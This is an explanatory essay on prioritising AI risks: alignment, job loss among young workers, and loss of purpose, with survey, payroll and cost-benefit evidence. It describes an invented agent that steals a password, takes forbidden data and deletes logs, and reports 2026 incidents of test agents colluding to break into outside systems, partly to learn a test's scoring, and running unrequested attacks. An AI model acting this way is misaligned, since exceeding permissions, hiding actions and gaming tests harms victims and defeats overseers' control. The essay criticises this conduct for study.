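# How to rank and sequence AI risks: technical safety, economic disruption and purpose after work

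## The three problems and what it means to put them in order

Ranking and sequencing AI risks means deciding which problems to work on first, which to work on at the same time and which to leave for later. A foundation with $10 million to give away this year has to make that decision, as does a labour ministry with room for one bill in the parliamentary session or a researcher choosing a subject for the next five years. Money or time they spend on one problem is not available for another. The three problems considered here are making advanced AI systems safe, managing the loss of jobs and incomes as AI takes over work, and helping people keep a sense of purpose when their work is no longer needed.

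Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to reconcile its accounts without using the payroll records. The job goes faster with payroll data, so the agent copies an administrator's password, takes the data and deletes the log entry. The harm from a bookkeeping agent is limited, but the same fault in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Technical safety is the wider field of research and engineering that keeps AI systems from causing serious harm, with alignment as its central part. Some writers also call a system "aligned" when it acts ethically, but that is a different property, since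 an AI that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned with its user and still acts unethically.

The economic transition is the shift from an economy that depends on human labour to one in which AI does most of the work. Economic disruption is the harm this shift can do through lost jobs, lost income and concentrated wealth, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. For example, in a town where an insurer's claims office and two call centres employ a quarter of the adults, AI systems might take over the claims and the calls within three years. Wages in the remaining jobs would fall because more people would compete for them, and the council would collect less tax just as more residents needed support.

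Purpose after work concerns whether people have structure, standing and reasons to act when the economy no longer needs their labour. Suppose the government now taxes the AI companies and pays every resident of the town a generous basic income each month, whether or not they work. A former claims handler of forty-five has money, good health and free days, but nobody would notice if she stayed in bed until noon. The payment replaces her wages, but people who lose their work also stand to lose meaning, mastery, a sense of belonging and status, according to Sterri's *AI and the Transition Paradox*, an essay on a University of Oxford ethics blog.

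### Importance, order in time and the next unit of effort

People who argue about priorities among these problems are often answering different questions. One person means that a problem matters most, another that it has to be solved before the rest, and a third that it should get the next dollar or hour. People can easily settle one of these questions and assume they have settled the others.

An old house shows how the most important problem, the first one to fix and the best use of one person's time can all be different. The wiring is the most important fault because it could start a fire. But the roof leaks onto the wiring, and water would ruin new cables, so the roofer has to come before the electrician. The owner has already booked both, has fifteen free minutes, and can't repair roofs or wiring. The latch on the garden gate is also broken, so a small child could walk out onto the road.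 Fixing the latch is the best use of those fifteen minutes, even though the wiring is a more important fault.

A problem's importance is the total harm it threatens, and it depends partly on values. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide to choosing research topics, points to the discount rate, which is how much less a person counts welfare just because it is in the future. Someone who counts future welfare fully will tend to rank extinction first. Someone who gives priority to people alive today might rank their living standards higher, although a catastrophe that threatened the future would threaten them too.

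A task should be done early if other tasks cannot succeed without it, or if the chance to do it will pass. Sequencing means working on one problem until it is solved, or nearly so, before turning to the next. Parallel work means working on several problems at the same time, even if unequally, so a funder who splits a budget 95 to 5 between two problems is still doing parallel work. Deferral means leaving a problem until advanced AI can help solve it, which makes sense only if the problem will still be solvable by then.

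How to divide effort among the risks depends on marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what others already contribute. The economists' guide suggests that a researcher write down, for each risk, how many people it affects and how strongly, how many others already work on it, whether the work has to pass a threshold before it achieves anything, and how tractable the risk is. The number of people and the strength of the effect are measures of importance, while the other entries help to show what an extra unit of effort would achieve. Thresholds matter because, for example, half of the campaign needed to pass a law may achieve nothing.

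A problem can be more important than another and still be a worse use of additional money. In an invented example, problem A threatens 10 billion wellbeing-years and problem B threatens 1 billion. A wellbeing-year is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Well-funded teams already work on A, and another $1 million would remove one millionth of the harm, or 10,000 wellbeing-years. Few people work on B, where the same $1 million would remove twenty millionths, or 20,000 wellbeing-years. Although A is ten times as important, the next $1 million would do twice as much good if spent on B. With other figures, B's advantage could disappear or reverse. A large enough difference in importance will outweigh any plausible difference in neglect.

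### Two views of the order

On one view, everything depends on alignment. If a superintelligence pursues aims of its own, no government will be able to tax it and distribute the proceeds, and the question of what people should do with their free time will not come up. If it is aligned, its operators can set it to work on unemployment and purpose, and it may do better than any ministry could today. The economists' guide describes the underlying danger as a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) that knows more and may want something else. An employer can usually live with this. But as the AI's intelligence outgrows the operator's, its information advantage becomes so large that the operator gets nothing it wanted, and the AI's preferences shape the world. People who reason this way want to solve alignment first and defer most of the rest.

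Others hold that people must work on the problems together, because what happens to one changes the chances of solving another. Sterri separates an "easy" question, what could replace work as a source of income and meaning, from a "hard" one, how to get from here to there. On his account, workers won welfare states and regulated working hours through organised struggle. Their strength lay largely in being able to stop production, a power that workers lose when AI replaces them. He therefore argues that a solution to the transition cannot be an "after-thought" to the development of AI. The economists' guide describes how the economy in turn affects safety: AI changes growth, which changes inequality, which changes how people vote and therefore how governments regulate AI, and regulation shapes a race between firms that could end in a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Some supporters of parallel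 work also fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

The two camps can agree about which problem matters most. Someone who believes that misaligned superintelligence is by far the worst outcome on the list can still favour working on the problems in parallel, if political decisions about jobs affect whether anyone builds such a system carefully. The camps disagree about how the problems depend on one another: whether solving alignment first would leave the others solvable later, and whether anyone can solve alignment while ignoring the others.

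### Where the boundaries run

The division into three is a convenience, and other people have divided the field differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to collect their divisions. It describes a database, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing lists and frameworks. The database classifies risks by cause (whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release) and by type of harm. The types of harm are grouped into 24 subdomains within seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

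Slattery and colleagues built the scheme by sorting risks into the six areas of a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. When risks did not fit, they changed the categories and sorted again. Failures of AI system safety were among the most common risks that did not fit, because the original taxonomy had no area for them. They therefore added alignment to a list that mainly covered social harms and misuse.

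The repository does not use the three problems as headings, but the nearest subdomains are easy to find.

| Problem | Nearest subdomains | What their definitions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency | Systems that deceive or seek power, that could cause mass harm, that fail under new conditions, or that nobody can explain |
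| Economic disruption | 6.2 inequality and employment quality; 6.1 power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Automated jobs, worse jobs, wealth and power in the hands of those who own AI |
| Purpose after work | 6.3 economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; 5.2 loss of human agency and autonomy | Less appreciation for human skill; people who can no longer shape a fulfilling life |

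Employment has a subdomain largely to itself, in the socioeconomic and environmental domain that also includes the devaluation of human effort (6.3) and the energy use of data centres. Purpose has no such subdomain. The definition of 6.3 mostly covers what people produce (art, writing, code, inventions) and what happens to industries and cultures when AI can produce it too. Subdomain 5.2 does mention a fulfilling life, but attributes its loss to people handing decisions over to AI systems or having AI systems make decisions that reduce their control. Neither definition quite describes the former claims handler, who makes all her own decisions and never sold anything creative.

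Other boundaries are just as awkward. Subdomain 7.1 combines two senses of alignment, since it covers systems that conflict with ethical standards as well as systems that conflict with their designers' goals. "Competitive dynamics" (6.4), the race between developers or states, is listed under socioeconomic harms, but the danger in its definition is the release of unsafe systems. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a separate classification, has a category for "irreversible change", meaning lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships that people may be unable to undo. A slow loss of purpose across a whole society would fit there quite well. It would also stand out more, because irreversibility gives a harm a claim to early attention that size alone does not.

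### What a ranking loses when categories overlap

Slattery and colleagues state that their domains overlap, but they filed each risk under the single most relevant subdomain and did not record how likely or severe the risks were or how they interact. This is reasonable for a catalogue but becomes a difficulty when the entries are ranked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked them using a panel of 272 experts and the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, the panel considered how much harm the risks in each of the 24 subdomains might cause by 2030. For each risk they rated, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that existing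 practices continue and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

Splitting a problem into several entries can lower its rank on such a list. A panel might expect loss of purpose to do 12 units of harm and unemployment 9. If the taxonomy splits purpose into three entries and the panel divides the harm evenly between them, each entry scores 4 and unemployment ranks first. If the experts instead count the whole harm under each entry, all three score 12, and anyone who adds them up counts the same harm three times. The actual study has this kind of overlap at the top of its table. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

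The list also treats causes and their effects as competing entries. The panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm if existing practices continue. Much of that harm would presumably come from unsafe systems released too early because of a race, so it would also count under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Adding the percentages would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. A funder who treats the 24 entries as separate risks could miss that slowing the race might reduce several of them at once.

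With pragmatic measures in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misalignment. This two-point difference is very weak evidence about which problem matters more, because the "catastrophic" level covered everything from, for example, one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses upward. A costly wave of unemployment and human extinction would each count as one catastrophe. The difference is even weaker evidence over a horizon longer than five years. Without the extra measures, the panel put the chance for misalignment at about 17%. The fall to 9% could mean that the experts think misalignment responds well to effort, or only that a higher figure has further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

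The order also changes with the wording of the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the reason may be that all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only in areas they knew, so each severity score came from between 34 and 163 people. The five most severe risks also scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, a gap too small to rank them meaningfully.

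Saeri and colleagues' figures are evidence about the importance of each risk over five years, with the weaknesses just described. The researchers did not ask how tractable each risk is or which measures would work, so a ministry could accept all the figures and still not know whether its single bill should deal with AI safety or unemployment insurance.

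## Find out how far each problem has already arrived

Before choosing which problem to work on first, it makes sense to check what has already happened with each one and how much time the forecasts leave. If AI is already closing off jobs, or will do so before alignment is solved, a funder who leaves the economy until afterwards will give the people affected no help in the meantime.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

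In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

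Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of that month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Like the bookkeeping agent that copies a password to finish its job faster, these agents went beyond what anyone had permitted. The developers were testing hacking skills, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be from a bookkeeping agent, and badly configured tests account for part of what happened. But an aligned agent would stay within its assignment even when a flaw in the test allowed it to go further.

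The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. Ordinary users don't get a version without filters, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this. The comparison is still worrying, because the more capable model overstepped more than four times as often. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also called Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it can do more damage when it oversteps.

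Technical safety is therefore already a practical problem, serious enough that both companies paused some of their work. The incidents are much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe, because the agents were pursuing a test score or a hacking task, and people found out and stopped them. Nobody has yet observed a system that humans could not stop, and the case for expecting one rests on argument and extrapolation.

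### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

No study discussed here finds that AI has caused mass unemployment. The strongest evidence of any effect on jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

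Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). With data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

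The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs at a higher rate than before, and base pay hardly moved. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to hand over whole tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where people mostly use it to assist their own work. This pattern fits AI better than a general slump in office work. The October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reported that declines were deepening for young workers in exposed jobs, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

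Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their own checks give several reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. With further adjustments for remote work and interest rates it is 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may be a separate cause, or it may be part of how AI does its damage, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.
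- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. Of a 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid the boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019.
- **The sample.** ADP's customers are not a cross-section of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that could be chance. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points.

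The finding is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one payroll company because the results agree in white-collar industries. They differ elsewhere, so the 19% can't be assumed to apply to all young Americans.

### Remote work as the other suspect

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect on the hiring of beginners that mostly comes from remote work. Many of the jobs that AI can do are also ones people can do from home, where beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so managers may hesitate to hire them. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work had a correlation of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1.

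Because AI exposure and remote work are so highly correlated, a researcher who leaves out remote work will attribute its effect to AI exposure. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects separately, each appeared to cut the share of juniors among new hires by 4 to 5 percentage points by 2025 in occupations with exposure well above average, relative to those well below it. When they estimated the effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. As an example, they compare financial analysts with construction carpenters, who can't work from home. Relative to carpentry, about one in 20 new hires for analyst jobs has switched from a junior to a senior.

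The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab partly concedes this. With its fullest set of controls, the decline in occupations exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

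Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on their payroll data and got a different answer. Adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15, and young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and classified workers as junior partly by position, while the payroll study used age. AI and remote work may also both be causes and reinforce each other. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that remote work split office jobs into standard pieces that machines could then take on.

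How a labour ministry should respond depends on which explanation is right. Better ways of training and supervising beginners at a distance could undo much of the damage if remote work is the main cause. But if the main cause is AI, the problem will probably grow as AI improves, and advice to managers won't be enough.

Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the matter. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a German study that found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment. It also cites a study of 110 economies in which advertisements for exposed occupations fell, but no faster for junior jobs than for senior ones. Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. The managers were less willing to use AI in place of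 a new recruit when the work required judgement. Their expectations are weaker evidence than payroll data, but they make the hiring decisions.

### Why unemployment has not jumped

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, unemployment should rise first among recent college graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because graduate unemployment is always high when a new class enters the market. The rate was 7.3%, within the 6.3% to 7.8% range since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When Fairlie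 and Wu also counted people who want a job but have stopped looking, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still had not risen significantly.

The national figures also show little sign of disruption. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). But the fall in the rate makes the job market look stronger than the number of people in work does. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reported that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year. The number of unemployed fell by about 0.9 million, so about 163.6 million people were in work, almost exactly as many as a year before. Retirement and tighter immigration rules probably explain much of the fall in the labour force.

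AI is also creating some jobs. Construction firms added 95,000 workers and factories 101,000 between January and October, partly because of the data centre boom, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). These jobs are little use to a 23-year-old who trained as a programmer, but they hold down the national unemployment rate.

A 19% gap, a flat graduate unemployment rate and 4.0% unemployment can all be true together, partly because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. That is around 4% of all jobs in the sample. An 11% fall in those jobs reduces the total by less than half a percent, and total employment in the payroll study grew by about 6% over the same period.

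People who miss out on one job can also take another. Imagine 100 graduates, of whom 60 find exposed jobs, 33 find other jobs and 7 find nothing. A few years later the figures are 51, 42 and 7. Employment in exposed jobs has fallen by 15%, while unemployment is still 7%. Some of the extra nine in other jobs may earn less or not use their degree, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure. The payroll data show a similar pattern, with growth in less exposed jobs making up for most of the decline. Other graduates may have stayed at university to wait out a bad job market. Fairlie and Wu's figures exclude them because the study covered only graduates who had not gone on to further degrees.

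The remote-work finding fits too, since it concerns the cause of the gap and not its existence.

It may also be too early to see an effect. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in the Census Bureau's first survey on the subject, in September 2023, according to the research group Employ America. More recently, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months with the question unchanged, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey counts a firm that drafts a few letters with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its claims department to AI agents. Spending is rising faster. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reported that the median firm's monthly spending on AI per employee had doubled since the end of 2025. Fairlie and Wu think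 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on graduates to be detectable. They also warn that the classes of 2027 and later could fare worse.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasts of when AI could do most human work differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. One of the earliest comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). This is a narrower ability than doing most human work, though a system that had it might soon learn the rest. In July, the forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032.

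In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%.

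To see how the spread affects planning, suppose a ministry starts work in December 2026 on a new system of income support that will take five years to draft, fund and roll out.

| Forecast | Date | Time from December 2026 | Result for a five-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, AI that builds its successor | End of 2028 | 2 years | 3 years late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 5 years 10 months | 10 months to spare |
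| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | About 20 years | About 15 years to spare |
| Experts' median | 2050 | About 23 years | About 18 years to spare |

If the experts' date is right, the ministry could wait until the 2040s to start and still finish in time. If the Metaculus date is right, it could wait ten months, so "alignment first, the economy afterwards" would work only if somebody solved alignment by autumn 2027. If Clark's date is right, the programme is late even if it starts today, and the ministry would do better to prepare something cruder that it can launch in two years, such as longer unemployment benefits. A short timetable puts as much pressure on safety research, so it is no reason to fund one problem over the other, but it leaves too little time to take them one after the other.

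The late dates may be too cautious, since the Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. There is also reason to doubt the early dates, because Clark helps run a company that sells AI, and because a system that can do a job in a laboratory may take years to reach a council office with old software and a cautious legal department.

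Disruption will also begin before the date in the table. If AI explains even part of the payroll gap, the harm to some workers began years before AI could do most work. Other workers might keep their jobs for years after it can, because customers want a person or the law requires one. Planners should treat the date as the middle of the transition, with considerable disruption possible both before and after it.

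### What has begun and what nobody can measure yet

Of the three problems, technical safety has most clearly arrived, with real break-ins and victims. Economic disruption is only partly visible. Fewer young Americans are working in occupations exposed to AI, at least at companies that use ADP. AI is a plausible cause, but researchers haven't managed to separate its effect from those of remote work and education. This is too little evidence to call a crisis, but enough that the claim that the economy can wait also needs evidence.

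Purpose after work has no comparable measurement, because about 163.6 million Americans still have jobs. The closest official figure covers the 1.9 million people who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. They are short of money, most of them presumably hope to return to work, and their neighbours have jobs. The former claims handler with a generous basic income would have no money worries and no job to go back to, and many of her neighbours would also be out of work. Research on unemployment and wellbeing offers some guidance, but it does not cover people in her situation. A proper measurement would need a large group of people with secure incomes whose work AI had permanently replaced, and no such group exists yet. A funder who gives purpose a low rank today is therefore guessing how bad the problem will be.

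## Estimate how much is at stake in each problem

Death, unemployment and a loss of purpose are different kinds of harm, so ranking them requires a common scale. Economists usually use money, but wellbeing-years also cover harms without an obvious price, such as a loss of purpose.

### What a smaller risk of death is worth

American government agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one of them on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, about the figure the agencies use. It measures how people trade money against small risks, and hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

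The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this figure to the danger that AI kills everyone. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A life is worth $10 million.
2. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000.
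3. People can spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year each, or about 6% of GDP.
4. Spending removes only part of the risk, so the amount worth spending also depends on how well it works.

For a cautious estimate, Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending (0.01), the risk (1%) and the value of a life (180 years of average consumption). An effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The product is 1.8%, so the country should spend at least $1.80 on safety for every $100 it consumes.

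His full model is more optimistic about what money can do. In the main case, the danger comes after 10 years and the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a lot when Jones alters one assumption at a time:

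| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

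The amount worth spending can fall to zero if two assumptions are less favorable to spending, or if one is unfavorable enough. If either spending were five times less effective than in the main case or the initial risk were 0.1%, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1% of the runs and nothing in 33.1%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs.

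One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, and Jones thinks it very likely that the world underinvests in safety. But the 65.1% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be right. The range for effectiveness is close to a guess because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact number. His comparison with Covid-19 doesn't establish that number either. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%, but he admits there is little sign that this was the right amount.

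The model is good evidence that a small risk of extinction can justify a very large budget for reducing it, even if people care only about themselves. But it doesn't support ranking safety above jobs, because it leaves out unemployment.

### How much risk is growth worth?

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether it takes a family from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $200,000 to $400,000. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and welfare never rises above a fixed ceiling.

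Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction every year, figures Jones invented for illustration. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, because after that the harm from a 1% risk of extinction outweighs the benefit of 10% growth. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years' consumption, which is still below that threshold.

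Under logarithmic utility, consumption must grow about 55-fold before the value of a year of life rises from six to ten years' consumption. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. With a curvature of 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk were 2%, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all under either utility assumption.

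Even unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only slightly. In a second version of the model, society takes a single risk at the start. With a curvature of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

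The curvature of utility also affects how much economic disruption matters. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the average consumption as to an average person, and with a curvature of 2 it is worth four times as much. A planner who believes in the higher curvature therefore has reason to care more about both extinction and poverty, and less about growth. There is a good case for the higher curvature, because logarithmic utility implies that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones himself finds unappealing.

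He also points out that the model leaves out safety research, and that it might be best to delay AI until the risk is lower.

### Unemployment and catastrophe in wellbeing-years

The two models put a value on lives and consumption, but losing a job can also harm people in ways that a benefit payment doesn't repair, so the next comparison uses wellbeing-years. Every input is invented for illustration, including the 0.7 points, which stand in for the measured effect of unemployment on life satisfaction.

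| Harm | People | Years | Points lost per year | Wellbeing-years lost | Equal to a catastrophe risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wave of unemployment | 10 million | 5 | 0.7 | 35 million | 0.04% |
| Long wave of unemployment | 100 million | 30 | 0.7 | 2.1 billion | 2.2% |
| Loss of purpose across the country | 340 million | 40 | 0.5 | 6.8 billion | 7.1% |
| Catastrophe that kills every American | 340 million | 40 | 7 | 95.2 billion | |

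The last column gives the break-even risk, the chance of catastrophe at which the expected losses are equal. For the short wave, 35 million divided by 95.2 billion is about 0.04%, or roughly 1 in 2,700. Above that, catastrophe is the larger expected harm. The long wave is 60 times as bad, so it outweighs any catastrophe risk below 2.2%.

These break-even risks apply only if the unemployment is certain to happen. A funder who thinks the long wave has a 50% chance of happening should halve the break-even risk for that wave to 1.1%.

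Other changes raise the break-even risk for the long wave. The table assumes that a life at 0 on the scale is exactly as good as no life at all. If the dividing line were at 2, each death would cost 5 points a year instead of 7, and the break-even risk would be 3.1%. Families suffer too, and if each unemployed person had two relatives who lost 0.3 points each, the loss per unemployed person would be 1.3 points and the break-even risk would be 4.1%. With both changes, it would be 5.7%. Reasonable people could therefore differ by a factor of five over the long wave. For the short wave, no change of this size would bring the break-even risk near 1%.

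Addition also hides things many people care about. On this scale, ten people out of work for 40 years lose as much as one person who dies with 40 years left, because ten times 0.7 is 7. Many people would say that no number of unhappy lives is as bad as a death, and they would rank catastrophe higher than the table does. Others would object that the table leaves out concentrated wealth. If a few owners of AI companies could dictate terms to a government, most residents might be no less satisfied with their lives for years, and the loss would not appear in the table.

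The figure for purpose is the least reliable because there is nothing to measure yet. The loss could be much larger than 0.5 points, or people might even be happier. The table includes purpose because a small loss can add up to a large total when it affects everybody for the rest of their lives.

### What experts say about the chance of catastrophe

To use a break-even risk, a funder has to compare it with an estimate of the actual risk. Jones cites a 2024 survey in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked more than 2,500 researchers published in leading AI outlets about existential risk from AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10%. At 5%, the expected loss from the catastrophe in the table is 4.8 billion wellbeing-years. That is more than twice the loss from the long wave, but less than the loss from the invented decline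 in purpose if that decline were certain.

These figures are unreliable for several reasons. The wording of a question was enough to produce the difference between 5% and 10%, which is as large as many real disagreements about AI. The average is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting what those systems will do to humanity, and since nobody has seen such a catastrophe, there is no record of past forecasts to check. The survey is also at least two years old, so its respondents had not seen AI agents break out of their tests in 2026.

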